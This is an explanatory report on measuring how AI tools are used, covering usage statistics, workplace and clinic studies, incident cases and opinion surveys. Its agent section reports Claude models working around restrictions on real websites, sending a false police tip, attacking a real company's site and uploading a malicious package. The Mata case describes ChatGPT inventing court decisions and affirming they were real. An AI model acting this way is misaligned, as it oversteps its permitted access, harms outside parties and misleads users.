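Anthropic publishes similar statistics for its chatbot, Claude, in a series of reports called the Economic Index. For the March report, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation, and sorted the conversations into work, personal use and coursework. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) added a label for what the person got from each one, such as a recipe, an explanation or a database query.

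### What people used ChatGPT and Claude for in 2026

The largest ChatGPT topic is what OpenAI calls practical guidance: how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, worked through OpenAI's files and found large changes in two years:

| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
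|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Any topic, if related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Looking things up accounts for about another fifth, roughly the same share as writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Most of the remainder is small talk, personal reflection, role-play and requests that the software couldn't classify.

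Anthropic found that tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, while personal use made up 42% and coursework 12%. The two companies define their categories differently, but the gap between 35% and 4.6% is too wide for definitions alone to explain. Neither company's figures are therefore a reliable guide to how the other's customers use AI.

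In the June report, personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more about medical problems, investments and emotional support. A person with a worrying symptom has fewer alternatives on a Sunday, when the doctor's surgery is shut, so the baseline for the same question may well depend on the day of the week. The records can't show whether the lack of alternatives is why people asked more medical questions at weekends.

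### What the records leave out

Even 23 labels are too few for judging a use. The woman's birthday invitation would count as writing. The man's question about chest pain would get the same label as one about pimples, and that label falls under practical guidance, as does algebra tutoring. A request only to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 might instead be labelled as a calculation, which falls under technical help. The pupil wouldn't appear in the data, because OpenAI samples only people who have given their age as 18 or over.

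People also use the same type of output for different purposes. When Claude produced a translation, Anthropic classified 42% of the conversations as work and 44% as personal. It also found that people supervise the same type of output differently in different products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in Claude's ordinary chat or its office tool, Cowork, had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool for programmers, the median session had one human prompt. More rounds give the writer more chances to catch mistakes, but the records don't show how many mistakes people caught.

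Programming, mathematics and data analysis fell to about a third of their former share of ChatGPT requests, but the number of these requests may not have fallen. If total requests tripled over the same period, people were asking for this help about as often as before. Some of this use has probably also moved elsewhere. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, and warns that its figures therefore probably understate business and technical use.

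The sorting of requests by use is uncertain. OpenAI's 2025 study put the share of requests unrelated to work above 70% by June 2025. OpenAI has since enlarged its sample and revised the figures for earlier months. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the new series the share had reached only 67.8% by September 2026. Both series move in the same direction, but a difference of a few percentage points between two uses shouldn't carry much weight.

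The privacy rules also hide rare uses. OpenAI withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer requests from a monthly sample of a million, so a use that makes up one request in ten thousand could go unreported. In a service with more than a billion users, such a use could still involve many people, and rare uses may include some of the most dangerous ones.

The most serious gap is that nobody records what happens after a conversation. The log of the man's conversation ends when he closes the app, so it doesn't show whether he then went to bed or to hospital. Anthropic does estimate whether conversations succeed, and found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after allowing for differences in task, model and country. But Claude judged the success, so a conversation that left the user with a convincing wrong answer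 could count as successful. The comparison also leaves out people who gave up on Claude during those six months, so the longer-term users may be those for whom it had worked from the start.

In the June report, Anthropic tried to fill part of this gap by surveying about 9,700 users and linking their answers to their usage. About 86% said AI had made them faster, and 68% said they were learning more. Anthropic concedes that people may lose skills while believing they are learning. METR's programmers and the Turkish pupils with GPT Base had similarly misjudged AI's effect on them.

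Outsiders can do little to check any of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of Claude conversations but ran the data collection itself. That is an improvement, and it would be a bigger one if the researchers could also ask some consenting users a month later how the advice had turned out.

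### Customer support: novices gained most

Employers are better placed to see results because they already measure their staff's work. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. In 2020 and 2021 the company gave some of them an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that suggested replies as they typed. Agents could use a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

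Because different agents received the tool in different months, the researchers could compare each agent's change in performance with the change among colleagues who didn't yet have it. This removes the effect of anything that happened to everyone at once, such as a buggy software update. On average, the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%.

The least experienced and least skilled agents gained about twice that. With the assistant, an agent two months into the job did about as well as one with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. One likely reason is that the tool learned from the company's own chats which replies worked well, so it passed on habits that the best agents already had.

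Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning. When the system broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The pupils with GPT Base did not keep an advantage, perhaps because they could copy its answers, while support agents had to decide whether each suggestion suited the customer.

The study has the weaknesses of most roll-outs. Apart from a small randomised pilot, managers chose who got the tool first, and their reasons may also have affected performance. The study covers one company and a tool that is now very old. A modern chatbot can answer many customers without an agent, so a tool used for the same purpose, resolving a customer's problem, may now replace novices instead of helping them improve. The tool was trained on the best agents' chats, but their less skilled colleagues and the company got most of the benefit, and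 Brynjolfsson and his colleagues ask whether workers should be paid for such data.

### A second opinion in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, tried an AI assistant for clinical decisions, where errors are far more dangerous. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study Penda carried out with OpenAI. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o and ran in the background while a clinician filled in the patient's record. The clinician still made every decision. The tool showed green if it found no problem, yellow for an optional warning and red for something the clinician had to look at before continuing.

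The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from more than 5,000 of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimated that using it throughout Penda would prevent a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14.

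In Nairobi the clinician works first and the AI checks, the reverse of the invented example in which a doctor checks a chatbot's translations. If AI Consult misses an error, the patient is usually no worse off than without it, and a false alarm mainly wastes the clinician's time. Its checking also doesn't get worse at the end of a long shift. This arrangement makes even a mediocre model much safer to use, provided that clinicians don't grow careless because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

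When Penda first installed the software, clinicians left more than a third of visits with a red warning unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues coach them and tracked how they responded, and the figure fell to about a fifth. A clinic that bought the same tool but skipped the coaching might get much less from it.

Fewer errors in clinicians' notes may not mean healthier patients. When Penda followed patients up, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover regardless of what the clinician records, so detecting a benefit takes a very large study or one that concentrates on sicker patients. PATH, a global health non-profit, set up a randomised trial of AI Consult to measure its effect on patients directly. Until such trials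 show an improvement, the evidence that the tool prevents errors is considerably stronger than the evidence that it improves health.

### Why counts of incidents are not rates

Two large public collections list cases in which AI has done harm or nearly done so. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects news stories and other reports that people submit. Editors decide whether each one qualifies and group reports of the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies much more on software, which searches the world's news for likely cases and groups the articles by event. Both collections can include unproven allegations, and both miss harms that nobody has written about.

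The number of reports about a use depends on three things:

R = N × h × r

*R* is the number of reports, *N* is how many times people use the tool for a given purpose, *h* is the chance that one use does harm, and *r* is the chance that a harm becomes a published report. We need *h* to judge how dangerous a use is, but the databases supply only *R*.

Suppose ChatGPT handles 100 billion requests in one month, and practical guidance and technical help each lead to 28 incident reports. These numbers are invented, but the shares of use below are real figures for September 2026.

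| | Practical guidance | Technical help |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Requests (N) | 28.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
| Reports (R) | 28 | 28 |
| Reports per billion requests | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chance that a harm is reported (r), invented | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harms per billion requests | about 1,000 | about 610 |

Technical help and practical guidance have the same number of reported incidents, but technical help has six times as many per request. Its harms may also be more likely to reach the news. Faulty code can take down a company's website in front of thousands of customers, while a man who follows bad advice about chest pain may die without his family ever learning that he asked a chatbot. If harms from technical help are ten times as likely to reach the news, practical guidance is more dangerous per request.

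Nobody knows the real values of *r*, and the available values of *N* are poor. The figures for technical help leave out Codex, so comparing them with reports that include Codex would exaggerate the danger. Rising counts over time are just as hard to interpret, since each year more people use the tools and more journalists look for stories about them. A safety agency could do better by following up a random sample of uses, as hospitals do when they audit patients' records.

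Incident reports are much better at showing how a harm comes about, and one thoroughly documented case can be more useful for this than many headlines.

### Invented precedents in a New York court

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving trolley had hit his knee on a flight to New York in 2019. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because an international treaty allows only two years to sue. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions that would help defeat this argument. The chatbot supplied several, with names, dates and quotations. Schwartz put them in a filing, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed in March 2023 without looking up the decisions.

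Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases. When Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them, Schwartz went back to ChatGPT and got text that looked like extracts from judgments. He also asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real. LoDuca sent the extracts to the court.

The important facts are court findings, based on a hearing and on the lawyers' admission of most of what had happened. In June 2023 Castel ruled that six of the cited decisions did not exist and that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. In a separate ruling, Castel dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late, so Mata probably did not lose because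 of the false citations.

Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about a lawyer using a reliable AI tool for assistance. He objected to filing its output unchecked, so his ruling is an unusually clear judgment of a use rather than of the tool. Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer hardly counts as a check, but anyone with access to a legal database can look up six cases in minutes. In the formula for weighing a use, the effort of checking was therefore low, and the loss from an uncaught error was high.

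Similar cases have since appeared in many countries, and the researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about them. The list is long partly because *r* is unusually high for this use. Opposing lawyers have good reason to check citations, and judges publish their rulings. An invented source in a student's essay may go unnoticed, so the length of the list doesn't prove that lawyers are especially careless.

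### A teenager and a companion chatbot

The evidence on emotional support is much less certain. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, for some months. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had a licensing deal with the company.

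Garcia alleged that her son became dependent on the characters, including one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from family life and gave up basketball. She also alleged that some characters posed as a therapist or a romantic partner, and that when he told one about his suicidal thoughts, the service neither alerted anyone nor stopped the conversation. She argued that the company had designed an addictive product and released it to children without adequate safeguards. The defendants denied liability.

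In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true and decide only whether they would justify a claim, though news reports often treated the ruling as a judgment against the company. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death. The company stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats in late 2025, which shows that it saw a risk or a liability but doesn't establish what caused this death.

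The case does show that a product's actual use can differ from its stated one. Character.AI reminded users that everything its characters wrote was made up, which suits a service for fiction. An assessor who accepted "entertainment" as the purpose would have had little reason to ask what a character should do when a child mentions suicide.

The way someone uses a tool can also change gradually. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, say in their lawsuit against OpenAI that he began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it about suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If he did start that way, any adult who had approved the chatbot for homework would have been judging a different use from the later one. Trials of therapy chatbots offer limited reassurance, because staff monitored the conversations in the best-known trial. A record of how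 many conversations move from homework to despair, and how the chatbot responds, would be more useful, but only the companies can compile it.

### Agents that affect people outside the stated use

In all these cases a person read the AI's output and then decided what to do. An *AI agent* takes actions itself, such as browsing websites, filling in forms or running code. It also chooses many of the steps, which is a problem for any method that begins by listing the people a use affects.

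On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including those of US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the incidents' overall impact as minimal.

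An assessor filling in the entry for that use beforehand would have recorded the purpose as testing or using a model inside an AI company, and the user as a member of its staff. Under "person affected", the assessor might reasonably have written "nobody". The entry would not have listed detectives in Philadelphia or a murdered person's relatives, whom a more plausible tip could have given false hope.

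Some earlier incidents had more direct victims. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests of hacking ability in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Following the test's instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library that programmers download from.

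Incident databases lack a denominator, but using all 481 million transcripts as one would make the rate of harm look far too low, because a model with no working connection couldn't have attacked anybody. The relevant figures are the number of runs that combined a hacking task with a live connection and the number of those that did damage.

A person can stray from a stated purpose, as Schwartz did when he treated a chatbot as a legal database, but an agent can do so without its user knowing and repeat the mistake many times before anyone looks. A use-case entry for an agent therefore also needs to list all the websites, accounts and files the agent can reach, and whether it can send, buy, publish or delete anything without a person's approval. An assessor can draw up this list without predicting what the agent will do, and can reduce the agent's access if the list is alarming. After the October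 findings, for example, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those in which nothing had gone wrong.

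## Surveys: opinions of "AI" compared with opinions of named uses

Usage records can't show whether people approve of the tools they use, since someone may use a chatbot every day and still wish nobody had invented it. Researchers usually study approval through surveys, many of which ask only about AI in general. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that 99 did not focus on any particular type or area of use. Yet they describe attitudes as highly sensitive to the area of use. People tend to favour AI that helps doctors make diagnoses and to distrust AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties.

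### What people picture when they hear "AI"

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation that takes no policy positions, asked 5,119 American adults what type of AI first came to mind (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% thought of robots and science fiction, 7% of images and videos, and 6% of generative AI or language models. The remaining answers were spread across many categories, including search engines, virtual assistants, nuisance calls and fraud. Only 1% thought of medicine, and less than 0.5% thought of schoolwork or driverless cars.

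Pew had never asked this question before, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew's earlier surveys therefore don't show what people had in mind when they gave their opinions of AI.

The same survey asked what effect AI would have over the next 20 years:

| Expected effect | On society | On me personally |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16% | 23% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 27% |
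| Negative | 40% | 31% |
| Not sure | 13% | 19% |

Pew also asked the 2,605 people who use chatbots how the tools affect their own lives, and they were much more positive about some effects than others:

| Effect of using chatbots on | Helps | Neither | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How productive I am | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| How informed I am | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| How creative I am | 43% | 35% | 22% |
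| How happy I am | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| My relationships with other people | 13% | 72% | 15% |

These answers are compatible with the pessimistic answers about society, because the question about society covers everyone over two decades, including the effects of future forms of AI, while the questions about chatbots cover one person's experience so far. A woman who writes reports faster with a chatbot may reasonably expect the same tool to put her neighbour out of work. The second table also leaves out the half of adults who don't use chatbots. When Gottfried and colleagues include them, the share who say chatbots help their productivity drops to three in ten.

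The contrast is sharpest for relationships. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. Half said that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% said it would make them better. In a survey eight months later, 15% of chatbot users said that chatbots hurt their own relationships. People may expect the harm to fall on others, to come later, or to come from some other kind of AI. They may also fail to notice it in themselves, as the programmers in METR's study failed to notice that they had slowed down. The two surveys can't show which of these explanations are right, but a single question about "AI and relationships" would have hidden the difference.

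### Thinking of oneself or of society

Polls on AI in general can produce very different results. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by Second Raven, compares two from 2025. In a poll by the market research company Ipsos, 42% of Americans said that AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 41% said the reverse. In Pew's survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

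The wording probably explains much of this. Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which brings to mind things people choose to buy. Pew asked how people felt about the increased use of AI in daily life and offered the answer "equally concerned and excited", which 38% chose.

To learn what people had in mind, Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults on 30 October 2025. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing when they answered. Most had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information. The other 36% had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. Their verdicts were very different:

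| What people had considered | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals only | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society as well | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that the outcome depended entirely on what people were thinking about. Its survey can't establish that, because the interviewer sorted people afterwards by the reasons they gave instead of randomly assigning them what to think about. Someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned unemployment to justify an answer that came from a bad experience with a customer-service bot. Second Raven also uses AI interviewing and recommends it as a remedy for misleading polls, which may bias it toward finding that ordinary polls mislead.

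Second Raven's overall result is a further reason for caution. Second Raven writes that the result "looked familiar", but only 20% of its respondents disagreed with the statement, about half the share in the Ipsos poll. Its sample or the answer options it offered must have differed in some important way.

Pew's February 2026 survey asked the same people to judge AI's effect on society and on themselves. Subtracting negative answers from positive ones gives −24 points for society and −8 for themselves, a gap of 16 points. The equivalent gap between Second Raven's two groups is 60 points. The questions differ, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that thinking about society makes people more negative, and that a good part of Second Raven's larger gap comes from differences between the people in its two groups. A better test would ask a random half of the sample to consider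 only their own lives before answering, and the other half to consider the whole country.

### From weather forecasts to faith in God

Naming a use changes the answers far more than rewording the general question does. In the June 2025 survey, Kennedy and colleagues asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas. At least a small role in searching for financial crimes was acceptable to 70%, and the same share accepted one in searching for benefit fraud. The other eight areas were:

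| Area | Big role | Small role | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% |
| Giving people mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% |
| Choosing who serves on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% |
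| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% |

People's general opinion of AI does not reliably predict their opinion of its use in weather forecasting or religious advice. Half of the sample was more concerned than excited about AI, but 74% saw a role for it in weather forecasting. At least 24% of the sample must therefore be in both groups, so at least 48% of the concerned people would let AI help to forecast the weather. By the same reasoning, nearly half or more of those who were not mainly concerned would keep AI out of religious advice.

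The list is less helpful for judging generative tools. Many of the systems that forecast weather or flag suspicious payments are unrelated to chatbots, so the gap between the top and bottom rows partly reflects different technologies. The entries are also too vague to count as use cases. "Mental health support" could mean a program that helps a crisis line decide whom to call back first, or a chatbot that replaces a therapist. Respondents may have answered "a small role" if they imagined the first and "no role" if they imagined the second. In a British survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute also asked about uses separately, but the results are useful here mainly for showing which groups disagree.

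### Five qualities that predict acceptability

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) studied which features of a use make people accept or reject it, using a list of 100 applications and a sample of 589 US adults. Its descriptions were more specific than Pew's. For example, one application was relying on an AI psychologist as the main source of mental health support.

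Each person saw 12 applications, drawn at random from either a personal or an organisational list. They first reported their experience with each one, then ticked any of five qualities that applied to it: it is risky, it benefits someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, or it reduces accountability. Finally, they rated how acceptable it was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

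The researchers then predicted each application's average acceptability rating from the share of people who had ticked each quality. They worked out the formula from 99 applications, used it to predict the rating of the hundredth, and repeated this for every application. The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone.

The qualities don't matter equally everywhere. The next table converts the researchers' results into the change in average rating when an extra ten people in every hundred tick a quality:

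| Quality | Personal uses | Uses by organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Benefits someone | +0.27 | +0.11 |
| Dishonest | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Unnatural | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.01 | −0.10 |

For personal uses, the perceived benefit matters most, and the effect of accountability is too small to distinguish from chance. Dishonesty and unnaturalness matter a lot for uses by organisations, where the effect of perceived benefit could be due to chance.

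The formula predicts a rating of 5.92 for an organisational use when nobody ticks any quality. In an invented survey about the hospital that has a chatbot write to bereaved families, 20% of people call the letters risky, 60% see a benefit and 30% think they reduce accountability. If only 10% call them dishonest and 10% unnatural, the predicted rating is 5.4, which is comfortably acceptable. If 60% call them dishonest and 70% unnatural, it is 2.7. The letters may be equally accurate and save the same amount of time in both cases, so an assessor who counted only benefits and risks would wrongly expect the public to accept them in the second case.

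The 91.4% may be inflated because the same people ticked the qualities and rated the application a few minutes later, so someone who disliked an application could have ticked everything bad about it. As a stricter check, Eriksson and colleagues worked out separately how people who found each application acceptable and people who found it unacceptable saw its qualities, then gave the two groups equal weight. This prevented a widely disliked application from looking risky merely because most of the people describing it were opponents. The five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation. This check may be too strict, since people who reject a use because they see a risk in it are giving a real reason. The true figure plausibly lies between 46.6% and 91.4%.

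The researchers also measured how closely supporters and opponents agreed on which applications were riskier and which were more beneficial, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.69 for risk but only 0.20 for benefit. Two people who disagree about a use may therefore largely agree that it is riskier than most, but disagree about whether it does anyone any good. In that case, a debate only about risk would not address their disagreement.

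In Germany, Brauner and colleagues had earlier collected opinions on 71 AI scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues report that perceived risks and benefits alone explained a very high proportion of the variation in how people valued these scenarios, and that benefits counted for more than risks. This seems to conflict with the American finding that two qualities aren't enough, but the difference may come from the scenarios. The German ones mostly described what AI might be able to do or bring about, whereas the American ones described people's decisions to use it. A manager who passes off a chatbot's letter as a personal one can sensibly be called dishonest, which makes little sense as a description of a future ability. If so, including the person who chooses a use in its description brings out moral objections that a description of the technology leaves out.

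### Why averages are easier to predict than people

A figure like 91.4% applies to average ratings, so researchers can't use it to predict what a particular person will think of a new use. An individual's rating depends on the application, but also on how lenient that person is about AI in general, on personal experience and on chance, such as a misread question. Averaging many people's ratings cancels out most of these differences and leaves what the raters have in common.

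The study's figures allow an estimate of this effect's size. Differences between applications accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, leaving 63.3% for everything else. Each of the 589 participants rated 12 applications, so each application received about 71 ratings. Averaging 71 ratings divides the 63.3% by 71, which leaves 0.9%. Differences between applications then make up 36.7 of the remaining 37.6 points, or about 98% of the variation in the averages. Someone who knew exactly how the public viewed every application could therefore predict the averages almost perfectly, but would account for little more than a third of the variation in individual ratings.

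That third is probably the best single estimate of how much the use matters to people's opinions. It is substantial, but it depends on what is on the list. Nuclear launches widen the range of opinions at one end, and 20 of the 100 entries, including thanking an assistant, concern how people treat AI rather than what they use it for. A list of ordinary office tasks would probably produce a smaller figure.

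Average ratings also don't show how much people disagree. A use with an average rating of 4 might leave everyone indifferent, or half the public might welcome it while the other half finds it intolerable. A school choosing a tutoring program would need to know which is the case.

### When a general attitude carries over

Much of an individual's answer doesn't depend on the use, and a general attitude to AI might explain some of that part. The best evidence that it does is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. People rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images of supply routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

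The strongest predictor of support across the six military uses was whether people thought AI was good for society. The survey measured this with questions unrelated to war, such as whether AI would bring economic growth or help governments manage crises. Each extra point on this seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 points for each extra point of willingness to use military force.

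Even so, the system that kills without human intervention had the least support in all nine countries. People who believed on principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were no more opposed than other respondents to the six uses taken together, but they were clearly more opposed to that one. A general question about "military AI" would have missed this strongly held objection.

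People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The researchers suggest that such people may think their country needs a powerful technology that its rivals have. Alternatively, some respondents may give high ratings to almost any statement, which would produce a link between support and perceived risks and exaggerate the link between support and perceived benefits.

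The carry-over is compatible with Eriksson and colleagues' results because it concerns differences between people, while their results concern differences between uses. Suppose two people both prefer satellite analysis to autonomous weapons, but one rates everything two points higher. The general attitude explains the two-point gap, and the uses themselves explain why both people rank them in the same order. A pollster who asks only about "AI" learns something about that gap but nothing about how people rank the uses.

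In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries who were asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The strongest predictor of a favourable answer was the belief that science and technology make the world better. This suggests that some people's general opinion of AI may partly reflect their opinion of technology as a whole, which facts about a chatbot are unlikely to change.

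This evidence is indirect because the survey didn't ask about particular uses of AI. Belief in science also adds less to the prediction than its rank as the top predictor suggests. Given one person with a favourable view of AI and one with an unfavourable view, the researchers' statistical model identified correctly which was which about 77% of the time. Without the question about science and technology, the figure was about 75%, because people's other answers contained much of the same information. In a group of four countries, Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, there was no link between optimism about science and approval of AI.

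### What people overlook in a concrete use

Questions about named uses have their own weakness, because they draw attention to whatever a user can see. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave each of 960 people in the United States one of 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso. The scenarios were designed to illustrate 12 ways in which generative AI fails, and many were based on reported incidents. Half of the participants read only about the use, such as asking Waso for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to think of something that could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong, which in this example was a recipe containing nuts.

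Before reading a scenario, participants mostly mentioned broad risks to society and culture. Reading one led them to name a wider range of harms, including injury, wasted time and trouble at school or work. The harms they named also depended more on the use than on the technical fault. Li and colleagues designed two scenarios around the same failure of common sense. In one, Waso recommended the recipe with nuts, and people foresaw bodily injury. In the other, it told someone writing a trivia quiz that no African country begins with K, and people foresaw the spread of a false belief. In both scenarios, people named similar harms whether or not they had been told about the mistake, so the use alone was enough to suggest them.

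But respondents focused on the output. When asked what could go wrong, 28% described poor-quality answers and 27% described made-up information. Very few mentioned how developers collect and use data, although the researchers had written scenarios with that problem in mind. In one, a student researching a current event receives long passages from an article behind a paywall. Someone who reads only that a student is looking up the news has little reason to think about who wrote the article or whether the developer had permission to copy it. Harm from how developers collect and use data is therefore easy to miss in questions about specific uses, even though such questions make other harms easier to see.

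The sample and the design may explain some of this. Of the 960 participants, 93% already used generative AI, and the few who didn't were more likely to object to the way developers gather data. One non-user described the technology as built on the theft of intellectual property. Most of the scenarios also asked people to imagine themselves as the user, which may be why they seldom thought of malicious use. They might have answered quite differently if asked to imagine being the journalist whose article Waso had copied.

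Li and colleagues left electricity and other resource demands out of the scenarios' failures because these demands are seldom visible in a single interaction with a chatbot. That was sensible for a study of incidents, but it meant that participants read about no failures of this kind. A survey could address this by describing a use in bulk, such as a whole country's homework requests for a year and the power stations needed to answer them, and then asking whether people still found it acceptable.

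## Which groups disagree about which uses

People often disagree about a use because they play different parts in it. When a hospital lets doctors translate discharge instructions with a chatbot, at least six kinds of stakeholder have an interest in the result, and each tends to know something the others don't:

| Role | In this case | Gains | Could lose | Knows best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The doctor | Time | Her reputation, if she misses an error | How carefully she checks |
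| Buyer | The hospital | Lower costs | Money, after a lawsuit | The price and the complaints |
| Affected party | The patient | Instructions without a wait | Health | Whether the text made sense at home |
| Worker at risk | The translator | Perhaps faster drafting | Income | Which mistakes are easy to overlook |
| Developer | The AI company | Sales | Customers | How the model does on tests |
| Regulator | The health inspectorate | Safer care to point to | Public trust | How other hospitals have fared |

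A hospital can be sincerely confident in an AI tool that its patients have reason to distrust. The hospital decides whether to buy the tool, but patients discover its failures and may not report them. For example, someone who takes the wrong dose at home because of the tool's error, feels ill for a week and recovers may never mention it.

### Facts, costs and values

Suppose the translator wants the hospital to drop the chatbot and the doctor wants to keep it. They may disagree about the facts. The translator may think the Somali versions contain many serious errors, while the doctor thinks they contain few. Having experts check a hundred documents for errors would settle most of that disagreement.

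Doctors, patients and translators may agree about the errors in AI translations but disagree about who should bear the harms. The doctor saves time, the patient runs the risk and the translator loses work. More testing can't resolve this disagreement, but dividing the benefits and harms differently might. For example, the hospital could use part of its savings to pay translators to check the documents where errors would be most dangerous.

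Or they may disagree about *values*. The translator may believe that a hospital owes a frightened patient a person who speaks their language, no matter how accurate the software becomes or how many translators keep their jobs.

Two questions help to tell these kinds of disagreement apart. Would you still object if the tool made no mistakes? Would you still object if nobody lost health, money or work? Someone who answers yes to both is objecting on values, and better software won't change their mind. Pollsters seldom ask either question, so we usually have to infer the kind of disagreement from the reasons people choose.

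### One survey, eight uses

*How do people feel about AI?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. The researchers recruited extra participants who had low incomes, had few digital skills, or were Black or Asian, then weighted the answers so that the overall results represented the country.

Respondents rated each of eight uses of AI twice, once for how beneficial it seemed and once for how concerned they were about it. Both scales had four steps, from "not at all" to "very". The *net benefit score* is the first rating minus the second, and runs from −3 to +3. A person who finds a use very beneficial and is fairly concerned about it scores +1. A score of zero can come from someone who is indifferent or someone who sees both great benefits and great dangers.

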